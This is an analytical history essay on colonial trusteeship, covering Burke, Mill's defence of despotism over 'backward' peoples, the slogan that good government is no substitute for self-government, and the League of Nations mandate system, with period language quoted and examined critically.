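# Colonial trusteeship and the principle that good government is no substitute for self-government

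## What trusteeship claimed and where the slogan came from

Colonial trusteeship was the doctrine that an advanced power may rule another people without its consent, for that people's own good, until the people can rule itself. European statesmen and officials used it to defend empire from the late eighteenth century to the middle of the twentieth. Its best-known formula is in Article 22 of the Covenant of the League of Nations, which the victors of the First World War wrote in 1919. Writing about the territories that Germany and the Ottoman Empire had lost, they declared that the well-being and development of peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves" formed "a sacred trust of civilisation". Opponents of empire used the slogan that good government is no substitute for self-government.

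Defenders of trusteeship promised good government now and self-government later. The slogan that good government is no substitute for self-government does not quite contradict that promise, because someone who uses it can admit that the foreign government is good and still refuse it.

Self-government, in this dispute, means a people's control of its own political institutions, whatever their quality. Self-determination is the right of a people to decide its own political status, including independence. A people can have one without the other. The Home Rule that British Liberals proposed for Ireland would have created a parliament in Dublin for Irish affairs, and so a good deal of self-government, but no right to leave the United Kingdom. In Newfoundland, the elected legislature, facing bankruptcy, voted in 1933 to suspend itself, and a commission appointed by London ran the country until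 1949. The legislature gave up self-government through something like an act of self-determination, though under heavy pressure from creditors.

### From the family trust to the East India Company

The word "trust" came from English property law. In a trust, one person, the trustee, holds property for the benefit of another, the beneficiary. The trustee has the legal title and makes decisions such as which fields to let, when to sell and where to invest. Unlike an ordinary owner, he must act in the beneficiary's interest rather than his own, and he must keep accounts and show them. Courts enforce these duties. If the trustee takes the rents for himself, the beneficiary (or an adult acting for a child beneficiary) can sue, and the judge can make the trustee repay the money or can replace him.

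A trust for a child has a natural end. In *Saunders v Vautier* (1841), a man had left money with instructions that his trustees keep it until the heir was twenty-five. The heir asked for it at twenty-one, and the court ordered the trustees to hand it over because he was of full age and nobody else had a claim to it. The law sets the age at which a child becomes an adult, so the trustee does not get to decide. There is no such age for a people, and much of the later quarrel over colonial trusteeship comes from this difference.

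In the 1680s, John Locke described government as a trust from the governed. On 1 December 1783, in the House of Commons debate on Charles James Fox's East India Bill, the Irish-born Whig politician Edmund Burke applied the idea to rule over a foreign people. The East India Company, a trading corporation, had come to rule Bengal and other parts of India. Fox wanted to transfer its government to seven commissioners named by Parliament. The Company's supporters objected that its charter was a right like any other, and that Parliament could no more take away its powers than a landowner's estate.

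Burke answered that the Company's chartered rights differed from those in Magna Carta, because Magna Carta limited power while the Company's charter created power and a monopoly. He argued that nobody has a natural right to rule other people or shut them out of a trade, so whoever holds such a power must ultimately use it for the benefit of those subject to it. That makes the power a trust, and "it is of the very essence of every trust to be rendered accountable". A holder who strays far enough from the purpose of the trust can lose it. Since the Company got its power from Parliament, it had to answer to Parliament.

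Burke set four tests for the misconduct: the interest at stake had to be great, and the abuse had to be great, habitual rather than accidental, and incurable in the Company as it stood. Much of the speech presents evidence on these points. The Commons passed the bill, but the Lords rejected it later that month after George III let peers know that he would count anyone who voted for it as an enemy. The king then dismissed the ministry.

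Burke defended only part of what became the doctrine of trusteeship. He did not argue that Indians were unable to govern themselves, or that British rule was training them to do it. He told the Commons that Indians had been a civilised people while the British were still in the woods. But he gave Indians no part in enforcing the trust. The bill would have moved power from one group of Britons to another. Parliament had helped to create the Company's power and would judge its use, and many members had money in the Company. A private beneficiary who distrusts the trustee can go to a court in which neither of them has a stake, but Indians had no such recourse under the Company and would have had none under Fox's commissioners.

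### The argument in four premises

Later defenders of empire supplied what Burke had left out. The full case for trusteeship has four premises:

1. The capacity premise: the governed people cannot at present govern itself well.
2. The benefit premise: the trustee would govern that people better than it would govern itself, and for its good.
3. The tutelage premise: the trustee's rule builds the missing capacity and then ends.
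4. The accountability premise: someone other than the trustee can hold it to its duties.

The conclusion is that the trustee may rule without consent until the people is ready.

The capacity premise cannot justify trusteeship without the benefit premise, because a people may govern itself badly and outsiders may still govern it worse. Together, these two premises would justify permanent rule by whoever governs best, which is more than most trustees openly claimed. The tutelage premise presents foreign rule as training for self-government, and so limits it to the time before the people can govern itself. The accountability premise is needed because every conqueror claims to act for the good of the conquered, and unless someone can check that claim, calling the rule a "trust" does not distinguish it from conquest.

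The premises are also in some tension. The capacity premise has to be true at the start and false at the end, and the trustee's own work has to make it false. A trustee who reports after a century that the people are still unfit to govern themselves gives evidence against his own tutelage. If he reports good progress, the subject people will want to know why he is still governing them.

Someone can grant all four premises and still reject the conclusion. The premises concern what a people can do, what its rulers would do, and who could check them, but the conclusion concerns a right to rule. To establish that right, a defender also needs a moral principle, roughly that people may be ruled without their consent if the rule serves their good and has proper safeguards. Hardly anyone accepts that principle for individual adults. A surgeon who is right that an operation would help still has to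 ask the patient. People do accept something like it for children, which is why defenders of trusteeship so often compared subject peoples to children or wards.

### How a sentence about Ireland became a slogan

The slogan's best-documented forerunner is about Ireland and comes from a speech that Sir Henry Campbell-Bannerman gave at Stirling, in his Scottish constituency, on 23 November 1905. He led the Liberal Party and became prime minister within a fortnight. *The Life of the Right Hon. Sir Henry Campbell-Bannerman, G.C.B*, by the journalist J. A. Spender, quotes the passage and explains the party's difficulty. The Liberals wanted to fight the coming election on free trade, and their organisers feared that Home Rule would frighten voters away, but dropping it would lose the Irish vote. Campbell-Bannerman and his colleagues chose a "step by step" policy, under which Home Rule would not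 come first in the new Parliament, but any smaller reform had to lead towards it.

At Stirling he advised an imaginary Irish Nationalist to accept an instalment of representative control, or any administrative improvement, provided that it was consistent with the larger policy and led up to it. He allowed that good administration was worth having for its own sake, but said that "good government can never be a substitute for government by the people themselves". The sentence was originally a condition on a compromise. The Irish should accept better administration, but the English should not assume that it would satisfy the demand for self-government.

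Earlier in the speech, Campbell-Bannerman had also attacked the capacity premise. The Unionists, who opposed Home Rule, had themselves reformed Irish local government and introduced land purchase schemes. He argued that such laws would have been absurd if the Irish were as depraved as Unionists claimed. Two days later at Bodmin, Lord Rosebery, a former Liberal prime minister, announced that he could not "serve under that banner". He objected mainly on tactical grounds, because he thought Home Rule would split the free traders and delay social reform. But he also appealed to his own belief about what would serve the welfare of the Irish people, which is close to the benefit premise.

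Campbell-Bannerman did not oppose the empire. In the same speech he hoped that Ireland would become a "contented portion of the Empire", and, as Cawood notes in *Sir Henry Campbell-Bannerman* (2024), he was careful to say that he opposed full Irish independence. In the terms used above, he wanted self-government for Ireland without self-determination. It is less clear whom he would have counted as "the people themselves" outside Europe. During the Boer War he pleaded for conciliation with the Boers partly because most white colonists in South Africa were their kin. In a 1901 speech at Peckham, which Spender summarises, he contrasted that war with the chastising of "some insubordinate tribe" in India. When his government granted self-government to the Transvaal in 1906, only white men got the vote.

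The shorter form, "self-government is better than good government", is less securely attributed to Campbell-Bannerman. Walter Runciman, the President of the Board of Education, used it in the Commons on 12 July 1910, two years after Campbell-Bannerman's death, while supporting a bill to give about a million women the vote. According to Hansard's *Parliamentary Franchise (Women) Bill*, he said the late prime minister "used to be very fond" of the saying that "self-government was always better than good government". Runciman had been one of Campbell-Bannerman's junior ministers, so his recollection is decent evidence that Campbell-Bannerman said something of the sort, but it gives no date or place. The citas.in page *Frases de Henry Campbell-Bannerman* lists the short form as merely attributed to him and adds that it had already appeared in print without a name attached.

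The wordings also commit a speaker to different things. At Stirling, Campbell-Bannerman said that good government cannot stand in for self-government, and someone who agrees can still think a country badly needs both. Runciman's version is a ranking that includes the word "always", so taken literally it means preferring even the worst self-rule to the best foreign rule.

Gandhi's wording, "Good government is no substitute for self-government", is closer to the Stirling sentence. It is also an attribution, but citas.in gives a definite reference, page 1 of his weekly paper *Young India* for 2 September 1920. The day is probably wrong, because *Young India* came out on Wednesdays that summer and 2 September was a Thursday, so 22 September is a better guess. Both dates fall in the month when Gandhi moved the resolution on non-co-operation with British rule at a special session of the Indian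 National Congress in Calcutta. His *Swaraj in One Year* (1921), whose title uses the word for self-rule, opens with his speech at that session. He may well have picked up the phrase from British politics, where Liberals had been using versions of it for years, but that is a guess.

### Two readings of the slogan

Runciman brought up the saying in 1910 to answer opponents of the bill, who held that women did not need the vote because a Parliament of men already looked after them. The exchange shows that the slogan can mean two different things. S. H. Butcher, the member for Cambridge University, pointed to the Married Women's Property Act of 1870, the guardianship law of 1886 and similar measures. He told the House he would see the matter differently if someone could prove that women's grievances could not be redressed without direct representation.

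On the instrumental reading of the slogan, self-government is the safer means to good government because rule by outsiders does not stay good. On this reading, the case for the vote is weak if the record Butcher cited is accurate and looks likely to last. Walter M'Laren accordingly disputed the record. He replied that men had passed those reforms only because women had agitated for them, and would have passed them sooner if women had had votes.

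On the intrinsic reading, self-government matters even where outsiders would govern better, so Butcher's record is irrelevant. Tom Kettle, an Irish Nationalist, took this line in the same debate. He agreed that women had on the whole received fair treatment in labour law, but asked the House to think of a slave whose master feeds him well and treats him kindly: "Does that make him less a slave?" One opponent had argued that women should have no say in a Parliament that governed India, and Kettle answered that India ought to have political autonomy as well.

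Arthur Balfour, the Conservative leader, supported the women's suffrage bill even though, according to Hansard, he expected the vote to change neither women's wages nor the laws Parliament passed. He also rejected any talk of a right to vote. He said that once a large part of a class feels its exclusion as an outrage, government over that class is no longer by consent. This argument is not instrumental, since he expected no better laws, but it depends on what the excluded people feel. Balfour thought there had been no grievance to remedy in earlier times, when women accepted their position. Applied to an empire, his view would give a people a claim to self-government only once enough of its members demanded it.

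Gandhi asked for no such sign, writing in *Young India* in 1931 that every nation is "fit to manage its own affairs, no matter how badly". This is an unusually blunt statement of the intrinsic reading. *Political Self-Government*, a selection of his sayings, reprints it.

The two readings challenge different parts of the argument for trusteeship. A critic who holds the instrumental reading disputes the premises about benefit and accountability, so evidence about how trustees behaved can settle the argument, in principle even in a trustee's favour. A critic who holds the intrinsic reading rejects the moral principle that connects those premises to the conclusion. Evidence of railways, courts or honest accounts cannot answer this objection, but the critic must explain why a people's control over its institutions is worth having when it uses them badly.

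### Dates

- 1783: Burke tells the Commons that the East India Company holds its power in trust and can forfeit it.
- 1905: Campbell-Bannerman speaks at Stirling on Home Rule for Ireland.
- 1910: Runciman attributes the shorter saying to him in the debate on votes for women.
- 1919: The victors of the First World War put the "sacred trust of civilisation" into the League Covenant.
- 1920: Gandhi uses the slogan against British rule in India.
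- 1960: The United Nations General Assembly adopts Resolution 1514 and rejects unpreparedness as a reason to delay independence.

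## Mill's defence of despotism over "backward" peoples

John Stuart Mill (1806–1873), the English philosopher who gave trusteeship its fullest defence, owes much of his fame to rejecting its principle, rule over people for their own good, in the case of individual adults. In *On Liberty* (1859) he argued that a civilised community may use force against an adult member only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant". In the next paragraph he excluded children, and then whole peoples, from this protection. He called despotism "a legitimate mode of government in dealing with barbarians", provided it aimed at their improvement and achieved it.

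Mill had helped to run such a government. He joined the London office of the East India Company in 1823, at seventeen, and drafted dispatches to its officials in India until 1858, when Parliament transferred the Company's powers to the Crown. His father, James Mill, had worked in the same department and had written a *History of British India*. Neither man ever went to India. As Lal notes in *Organic Conservatism, Administrative Realism, and the Imperialist Ethos*, Mill introduced himself on the first page of his autobiography as the son of the *History*'s author. He defended the Company's record in its last months and, according to Tunick (2006) in *Tolerant Imperialism*, praised it for better infrastructure, health care and schools.

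### From utility to despotism

Mill did not rest liberty on a natural right. His argument for the exception uses the same premises as his argument for the rule, and it has five steps:

1. Utility is the final test in ethics, and it includes "the permanent interests of man as a progressive being".
2. Liberty serves those interests because free people can improve one another by argument and persuasion.
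3. Liberty therefore does this work only among people who are able to improve through "free and equal discussion".
4. Peoples stand at different stages of development, and some have not yet reached that point.
5. The best government for any people is the one that carries it to the next stage, and for some peoples that is a despotism.

Mill sets two limits on despotism. It must actually improve the people it governs, so a despot who means well but achieves nothing does not meet his condition. It is also no longer justified once conviction and persuasion can guide the people, a stage Mill thought all the nations he was discussing had reached long ago.

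The third step is the doubtful one. The threshold sounds low, since adults in every known society argue with one another and sometimes change their minds, and *On Liberty* has no test for which peoples fall below it. Mill's treatment of the Mormons makes the difficulty plainer. He disliked polygamy, but he wrote that he knew of no right of one community to force another to be civilised, and he told the Mormons' critics to send missionaries. Chiu and Taylor, in *The Self-Extinguishing Despot* (2011), defend his consistency by arguing that he believed persuasion could work on Mormons but not on "barbarians". But British missionaries had been preaching in India for decades, presumably because they believed that Indians could be persuaded too.

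### The stages of society

Mill supplied the detail two years later in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). A government does two things, he argued: it manages public business, and it shapes the character of the people. The second matters more, because good administration depends on the qualities of the human beings who carry it out and keep watch over it. He would forgive a government almost any other fault if it helped its people to take the next necessary step. He did not number the stages, but the main ones in chapters 2 to 4 are these:

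| Condition of the people | What it still has to learn | Government suited to the next step |
|---|---|---|
| "Savage independence" | Obedience | An absolute ruler, very often a foreign one |
| Aversion to steady work | Industry | Compulsion to labour |
| Slavery | Acting on general rules without a master standing by | "Leading-strings": a ruler who has force but seldom uses it |
| Submission to local tyrants | Resistance to oppression | A central monarch who sides with the oppressed against local lords |
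| Village or town loyalties only | A sense of common national interests | A central monarch, ideally with advisory bodies drawn from the localities |
| General advancement | Continued improvement | Representative government |

Mill said that a ruler may use leading-strings, the straps with which parents held up a child learning to walk, only to train a people to walk alone. He included even slavery under compulsion to labour, as something that might speed up the beginnings of industrial life. He confined this excuse to a very early state of society, and said that any modern society that adopted slavery would be relapsing into something worse than barbarism.

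Chiu and Taylor find a further step in Mill's argument in his *Principles of Political Economy*. A peasant who pays a fixed rent keeps whatever he grows beyond it, so he has a reason to plan, save and control himself, and a people needs these habits to resist demagogues. Indian peasants had a customary right to stay on their land, but the state, as landlord, could keep raising what they owed. When it did so to collect more revenue, it removed the incentive that was supposed to teach them these habits.

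Mill also required that a government not make its people unfit for later steps. He thought the priesthood of ancient Egypt and the paternal despotism of China had raised their peoples to a certain level and then stopped them there, because neither left room for the mental liberty that further progress needed. The ancient Jews also had kings and priests, but they had prophets who could denounce both with divine authority. Mill compared these prophets to a free press. So even an improving despotism needs critics the despot does not control.

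In chapter 4, Mill defends rule by foreign despots on the ground that native rulers usually share the faults of their people, while rulers from a more advanced society may not. Subjection to such foreigners, he says, is "often of the greatest advantage to a people", despite "its inevitable evils". In chapter 18, *Of the Government of Dependencies by a Free State*, he adds that a good native despot is a rare accident, but a civilised country ought to be able to send out good rulers one after another. He does not expect any country to reach this ideal, but he calls rulers who do not even aim at it "selfish usurpers".

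### The case against the good despot

Chapter 3 of the same book contains one of the best-known attacks on benevolent despotism. In it, Mill answers a common saying that absolute monarchy would be the best form of government if one could be sure of a good despot.

Mill's first objection is that a good monarch would not be enough. He would have to be "all-seeing", correctly informed about every branch of administration in every district, and able to give all of it proper attention in a twenty-four-hour day. Failing that, he would have to choose a great many honest and able administrators, as well as the few people fit to supervise them. Mill thought this task so demanding that a good man would hardly accept it except to escape intolerable evils and prepare for something better.

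He then supposed that someone had solved this problem, and asked what the country would have gained. It would have one man of superhuman energy "managing the entire affairs of a mentally passive people". Most people take the trouble to think about a practical question only if their thinking might affect the outcome. Under a despot it cannot, so they lose interest in public affairs and stop learning about them. Their sympathies shrink as well, because people come to care about things by acting for them. Mill contrasted such subjects with the citizens of Athens, who sat on juries and voted in the assembly, and with Englishmen of his own day who served on juries and in parish offices. These duties made them weigh interests other than their own.

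Mill judged a good despotism more harmful than a bad one in a country "at all advanced in civilization". A selfish despot may leave people alone once he has his pleasures, while a good one insists on improving how they run their own affairs. Mill believed that two generations of mild rule under Augustus had left the Romans without the spirit to rebel against Tiberius.

Mill's position does not fit neatly under either reading of the slogan about good government and self-government. He valued self-government for its effects rather than for its own sake, but the effects he cared about most were on the citizens' own abilities, so a record of honest courts and low taxes would not have satisfied him. He would have denied that the despot's government was good, because it left out what he called the principal element of good government, "the improvement of the people themselves".

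Mill also made the more familiar argument that rulers overlook the interests of people who have no power, even when they wish them well. He thought, for example, that members of the British Parliament sincerely wanted to help the working classes, but that hardly any of them ever looked at a strike as a working man would.

### Whether he can hold both views

Mill thought he could defend despotism over "backward" peoples without contradicting his case for self-government, and formally he was right. In chapter 3 he asked which government is best where people have the qualities to make any form of government work, and he allowed despotism "as a means to some temporary purpose". The despotism he defended elsewhere is such a means. Chiu and Taylor call it self-extinguishing, because the despot justifies his rule by making himself unnecessary. Mill argued that education would bring this about, since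 any education that does more than turn people into machines eventually makes them demand control over their own actions. His example was the Jesuits, who taught the French philosophers of the eighteenth century, probably without intending to encourage such demands.

Mill's explanation of passivity applies to peoples at every stage, not only advanced ones. If people learn to care about public affairs by taking part in them, they will fail to learn while someone else does everything. Mill partly admitted this. In chapter 18 he distinguished peoples who need a despot to teach them obedience from peoples who have already learned it too well. Despotism in itself does the second group no good, he said, and their hope lies in a good despot who will actively improve them. He had described Asian peoples in these terms, as stagnant and submissive. India was therefore the sort of case in which he recommended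 foreign despotism and in which his own objection to despotism was strongest. Leading-strings answer the objection only if the ruler leaves the people a good deal to do.

Chiu and Taylor ask why any despot would work patiently towards his own removal, and they think Mill's answer is underdeveloped. Mill relied partly on despotic rule having results that the rulers did not intend, as with the Jesuits, and partly on disinterested experts. His own chapter 3 gives reason for doubt. There he imagined a monarch who allowed a free press and elected councils, and then found the majority against him. The monarch would have to give way, and so stop being a despot, or use his power to put the opposition down.

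### Who should govern a dependency

Mill sorted Britain's larger dependencies into two classes. He considered those in America and Australia ripe for representative government, and thought Britain should let them separate if they deliberately wished to after a full trial of the union. He put India in the second class, "at a great distance from that state", and did not discuss its separation.

Mill thought foreigners were likely to govern a dependency badly. They have to learn slowly what a local person of ordinary ability knows almost by instinct. They depend on local informants without knowing whom to trust, and tend to trust the most servile. They are apt to despise the people they govern, who find it hard to believe that foreigners mean them any good. In his view, one people cannot govern another in the proper sense of the word. It can use the other as "a human-cattle farm" or appoint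 some of its best men to look after the other's welfare, but it cannot attend to that welfare itself.

Mill therefore opposed rule by a minister answerable to Parliament, which most people thought the natural arrangement. English voters knew almost nothing about India and interfered mainly in the wrong places. Many were demanding optional Bible lessons in government schools, which they thought fair. Mill pointed out that no Hindu parent would believe the lessons were really optional, just as Irish Catholics would not send their children to schools that might make them Protestants. English settlers were worse, because they thought Indians "mere dirt under their feet" and had friends at home and a press that listened to them. When the English public did take up an Indian cause out of a sense of justice, the cause was likely to be that of a deposed prince or a privileged landholder, because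 poor Indians had no way of reaching the public in England.

From this Mill drew the general principle that responsibility to the governed is the best security for good government, but responsibility to anyone else is "as likely to produce evil as good". This is a serious problem for Burke's remedy, which was to make the East India Company answer to Parliament.

Mill preferred a permanent specialised body modelled on the late East India Company, with the home government keeping only a right to inspect and to veto. The Company's officials went out young, worked their way up, and kept their posts when the ministry in London changed. The reforms of its last decades had left it little to gain from misgovernment. The Crown in effect chose the governor-general, who probably had no friends in the Indian service and so no favourites to promote. Mill feared that Britain and India would both suffer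 greatly from the Company's abolition. According to the magazine Standpoint, he was defending the rule of disinterested experts rather than empire as such. That is roughly true of this chapter, although he was also defending his former employer.

Mill admitted that "real good government is not compatible with the conditions of the case". His solution was an expert body, which settlers and missionary societies would find harder to pressure but which Indians could not hold to account. For outside criticism, he relied on publicity and on the one or two people in Britain who might know enough to form a useful opinion. He had said that members of Parliament who sincerely wished workers well could not see a strike from the workers' side, yet he gave no good reason to think that Company officials would understand how peasants saw a tax demand.

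### Freedom and a people's own struggle

In the same year as *On Liberty*, Mill argued in *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* that a free country should not, as a rule, help another people to overthrow its native rulers. He thought the only valuable test of a people's fitness for popular institutions was whether enough of them were "willing to brave labour and danger for their liberation". He argued that freedom handed over by outsiders would not last, because people become attached to what they have fought for, and the fight teaches them to put their country's interest above their own.

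Mill made an exception for a people under foreign rule. Such a people may love freedom and be quite able to use it, yet lose to a much stronger foreign army, so its defeat does not show that it was unready for freedom. Hungary was likely to win its independence from Austria in 1849 until Russia sent troops to help the Austrians. Mill thought Britain would have acted honourably if it had threatened to fight on the Hungarian side.

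None of this protected the peoples he called barbarous. Mill gave two main reasons in the essay, reprinted in full in *The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume XXI*. Rules between nations depend on reciprocity, and he held that barbarians could not be relied on to keep any rules. He also thought they were likely to benefit from conquest, as he believed the Gauls had benefited from Rome. He concluded that they had no rights as a nation, except to treatment that would prepare them to become one as early as possible. He still held their conquerors to the ordinary morality between human beings.

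Mill's argument that freedom lasts only where people have fought for it is hard to reconcile with his theory of tutelage, because it means a trustee cannot secure lasting freedom by granting independence to well-taught pupils. Mill could reply that the trustee teaches only the earlier lessons, in obedience, industry and respect for law. But then the last lesson has to be a struggle, and the only government to struggle against is the trustee's. On that view, a serious revolt would be evidence that the training had worked. Mill did not draw this conclusion, though it follows naturally from what he wrote.

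### The dispute over Mill's liberalism

Modern critics tend to see the exception for "barbarians" as part of Mill's liberalism, not a lapse from it. In *Liberalism and Empire* (1999), Uday Singh Mehta argues that Mill put progress above consent and made individuals' rights depend on their people's collective history. On Tunick's summary, Mehta thinks that Mill treated Indian life as provisional and in need of correction by enlightened guides, and never considered that Indians already had a complete way of life that made sense to them. Mill could have met the charge about Indian life by learning more about India, but he could not have met the charge about consent, because he did put progress above it.

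Bhikhu Parekh objects to Mill's idea of progress. Tunick quotes his charge that Mill wanted to impose a "monistic vision of the good life", with no room for traditional or communal ways of living. Jennifer Pitts complains that Mill avoided asking whether colonial rule was inherently prone to abuse, and offered only a rough contrast between barbarian and civilised societies. As Chiu and Taylor point out, the complaint about the rough contrast is hard to square with the stages Mill sets out in *Considerations*. The complaint about abuse is also too strong, since much of chapter 18 describes abuses, though Mill treated them as a problem of organisation and not as a reason for Britain to leave.

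Tunick answers Parekh by arguing that Mill took civilising a people to mean establishing the rule of law, secure property and the habit of cooperation. Mill also worried that civilisation, once achieved, would threaten individuality, and he tolerated Indian practices that he thought illiberal. Tunick distinguishes the empire Mill defended from the one that existed, in which the Company's rice monopolies contributed to the famine of 1770 that killed a third of Bengal's people. This reply substantially weakens the charge that Mill wanted forced assimilation. But it does not answer Mehta's first charge, because a tolerant despot still rules without consent. Inder Marwah's *Liberalism, Diversity and Domination* (2019) is another partial defence of Mill.

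### India in 1858

India at the end of Company rule is a fair test of Mill's criterion of readiness, because he had worked on its affairs for most of his life. If the criterion is the ability to improve through discussion, some Indians plainly met it. In 1841 the journalist Bhaskar Pandurang Tarkhadkar, who learned his liberal ideas at English-language schools in Bombay, published eight letters in the *Bombay Gazette* attacking British rule. Mill could answer that a few educated men don't show that a whole people is ready, but he never said how large a share of a people had to qualify.

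Mill's requirement of common national feeling leads to a conclusion closer to his own view. He granted that the people of an Asian village might have run a tolerably effective popular government on that scale, but thought they would have little sympathy with anything beyond the village. This is a reason against setting up an Indian parliament at once, but not much of one against representative bodies with a power to advise. Mill had recommended such bodies for peoples in this condition, yet his plan for governing India in chapter 18 does not include them.

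Another of Mill's tests was whether a people would struggle for its freedom. In the rebellion of 1857, large numbers of Indians risked their lives against a foreign government, and by the reasoning Mill applied to Hungary, their defeat did not show that they were unready for self-government. He could fairly reply that many of them fought to restore the Mughal emperor or dispossessed princes, not for popular institutions. One centre of the revolt was Oude (now Awadh), a kingdom the Company had annexed in 1856. Mill defended the annexation as a duty long overdue, because Oude's rulers had governed so badly. By his own account, though, British troops had protected such rulers from their subjects, which removed the fear of rebellion that used to restrain them. Britain had therefore helped cause the misrule that he gave as the reason for British government. Mill's criteria give conflicting answers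 about India, and he named nobody except the governing power to apply them.

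## The League of Nations mandates: a supervised trust

Article 22 of the League Covenant put the governing power under a supervisor, which Mill had not done. One of the victors of the First World War would govern each former German or Ottoman territory and report on it to the League every year. The territory was called a mandate, and the state that governed it was called the mandatory. Colonial powers had already promised to look after Africans at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, but as Forji Amin (2026) notes in *From Colonizers to Guardians*, they had mostly left each power to enforce the promise on itself. The mandates were the first serious attempt to make the accountability premise true.

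### The bargain over the German colonies

Jan Smuts, the South African general and statesman, sketched the scheme in December 1918 in a pamphlet called *The League of Nations: A Practical Suggestion*. He wanted the League to take over the territories of the fallen Russian, Austro-Hungarian and Ottoman empires. He expected joint rule by several powers to end in paralysis, so the League would appoint a single state to act for it in each territory. The League would keep ultimate control, and the inhabitants could appeal to it if the appointed state grossly breached the terms.

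Smuts left the German colonies in Africa and the Pacific out of his plan because he thought their inhabitants were barbarians to whom ideas of self-determination could not apply. South African troops had occupied one of these colonies, German South West Africa, and his government wanted to keep it. His plan provided supervised trustees only for peoples he considered nearly ready for self-government, leaving those he considered least able to look after themselves without protection.

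US President Woodrow Wilson applied the idea to the German colonies. His Fourteen Points of January 1918 had promised colonial populations only that their interests would weigh as much as the claims of the governments in dispute. Britain accepted mandates, but its self-governing dominions wanted to annex territory. South Africa wanted South West Africa, Australia wanted New Guinea, and New Zealand wanted Samoa. On 30 January 1919 the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, proposed three classes of mandate as a compromise. The minutes are in *Secretary’s Notes of a Conversation Held at Mr. Pichon’s Room* (1919), published by the Office of the Historian of the US State Department.

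Wilson argued that day that the system existed to protect and develop the governed people, not merely to satisfy the mandatory. He said that handing a people over for ever, with no voice in its future, would break the principle of self-determination, and that a people under tutelage needed some way to express itself to a responsible body. But he also reassured the dominions that he expected three negative votes to block any action by the League's Council, so it could not impose harmful conditions on a mandatory. If South Africa governed South West Africa as well as it had governed itself, he said, the two would end up married. William Hughes, the Australian prime minister, complained that he would have to sell his voters a principle that nobody in the room could define.

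### The opposite of imperialism

The finished article, *Article 22 of the Covenant of the League of Nations*, entrusts the "tutelage" of these peoples to "advanced nations" acting on behalf of the League. Leonard Woolf, a former colonial official in Ceylon who had become a critic of empire, made the best contemporary case for it. He called the new system the opposite of imperialism in *Mandates and Empire* (1920), a pamphlet for the League of Nations Union, a British group that campaigned for the League.

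His argument was based on sovereignty. An imperial power claimed sovereign rights over the land it had seized, so in practice it could do what it liked with the people there, and no outsider had standing to object. Under Article 22, the League was the trustee and the mandatory only its agent, with limited powers that a written document would set out. The agent had to put the inhabitants' well-being first and could not favour its own traders over those of other countries.

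Woolf accepted the premise that Africans did not yet have the capacity for full self-government, but he blamed Europe for this. He argued that Europeans had broken up institutions that suited African society and imposed a political and economic system that they had never taught Africans to use. His remedy was education, along with a share in government that grew as education spread. He thought Africans everywhere could already run local government, but that no imperial power in Africa had tried to let them. In British East Africa the government raised more than £325,000 a year, mainly from Africans, and spent £1,200 on schooling for a population of nearly three million.

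Woolf tested the benefit premise by comparing land policy in two regions. In British West Africa, the government treated land as the property of African communities, and exports came to between ten shillings and £4 or £5 a head. In British East Africa, where white settlers had taken the best land and used taxes and other pressure to get labour, exports were under two shillings a head. Woolf admitted that West Africa is more fertile, but the figures showed that Africans who worked their own land could produce for export. He wanted every mandate to forbid the sale of land to Europeans and all forced labour.

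Woolf thought none of this would happen unless the League kept real powers. It had to set each territory's form of government and revise it step by step towards self-government. It also needed a commission to inspect the territories and investigate complaints, and the power to change or revoke a mandate. Without constant control, he thought, the system would be a sham. He also thought it indefensible to govern one African territory for its inhabitants and the neighbouring colony for its owners, and he wanted to extend the system to all subject peoples.

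This is probably the strongest version of the argument for trusteeship. Woolf set out a programme for tutelage and a procedure for accountability, and he said in advance what would count as failure. In a footnote, he already worried that the Allies' Supreme Council seemed to be taking over decisions that belonged to the League.

### Lugard's second beneficiary

Sir Frederick Lugard, a former governor-general of Nigeria, had a different idea of what a trustee might take for itself. Lugard (1922), in *The Dual Mandate in British Tropical Africa*, printed the phrase "sacred trust" on the title page and argued that Britain held its African territories for two beneficiaries: Africans, whose progress it had to promote, and the rest of the world, which needed their products. Ezekwem writes in a review of the same title that the book became a handbook for British administrators throughout tropical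 Africa.

Lugard admitted that Europeans had not gone to Africa out of pure philanthropy. He called the tropics "the heritage of mankind" and argued that a colonial power had no right to keep their produce for itself, nor the inhabitants to withhold it from people who needed it. No court would have let a family trustee share out the estate in this way. Lugard saw no real conflict, because he believed development served both sides. Africans, he said, gained a market for palm nuts that had been rotting in the forest, as well as railways, courts and an end to slave-raiding. He reported that native courts in Nigeria had freed more than 50,000 slaves.

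His argument is strongest in places like Nigeria, where most Africans had kept their land and sold what they grew, a policy Woolf had praised. It is weaker wherever a mine or plantation wanted labour that Africans did not want to give. The second beneficiary appears in Article 22 itself as well as in Lugard's argument, since the article guaranteed the other members of the League equal opportunities for trade in the Central African territories.

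In his last chapter, Lugard answered critics of empire, including Woolf, whose book *Empire and Commerce in Africa* he read "with amazement". He thought there was unrest in India and Egypt because the British had taught people there the value of freedom: "Their very discontent is a measure of their progress." He would also have counted contentment as a sign of good government, so it is hard to see how the governed could have persuaded him that the rule was bad. From 1923 he was the British member of the commission that supervised the mandates.

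### Three classes, and who assigned them

Article 22 describes three kinds of territory, which officials came to call A, B and C mandates. The populations below come from the notes to the Office of the Historian's *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*.

| Class | Territories and mandatories | Grounds given in Article 22 | The mandatory's role | Population, 1931 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
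| A | Britain: Iraq, Palestine and Transjordan. France: Syria and Lebanon | Developed enough for provisional recognition as independent nations | Advice and assistance until they can stand alone | 4.0 million, without Iraq |
| B | Britain: Tanganyika, parts of Togoland and the Cameroons. France: the rest of both. Belgium: Ruanda-Urundi | At a stage that requires outside administration | Full administration, with bans on abuses such as the slave trade, and open trade | 12.5 million |
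| C | South Africa: South West Africa. Australia: New Guinea, and Nauru for the British Empire. New Zealand: Western Samoa. Japan: islands in the North Pacific | Sparse population, small size, remoteness, or nearness to the mandatory | Administration under its own laws, as part of its own territory | 0.8 million |

The classes were supposed to follow each people's stage of development, but the grounds for class C, such as having few neighbours or living next to South Africa, had almost nothing to do with a people's ability to govern itself. In January 1919 Lloyd George had given New Guinea as an example of the middle class of mandate, but it ended up in class C under Australia, which had wanted to annex it. Class C is easier to understand as a concession to win the dominions' consent than as a finding about Samoans or New Guineans.

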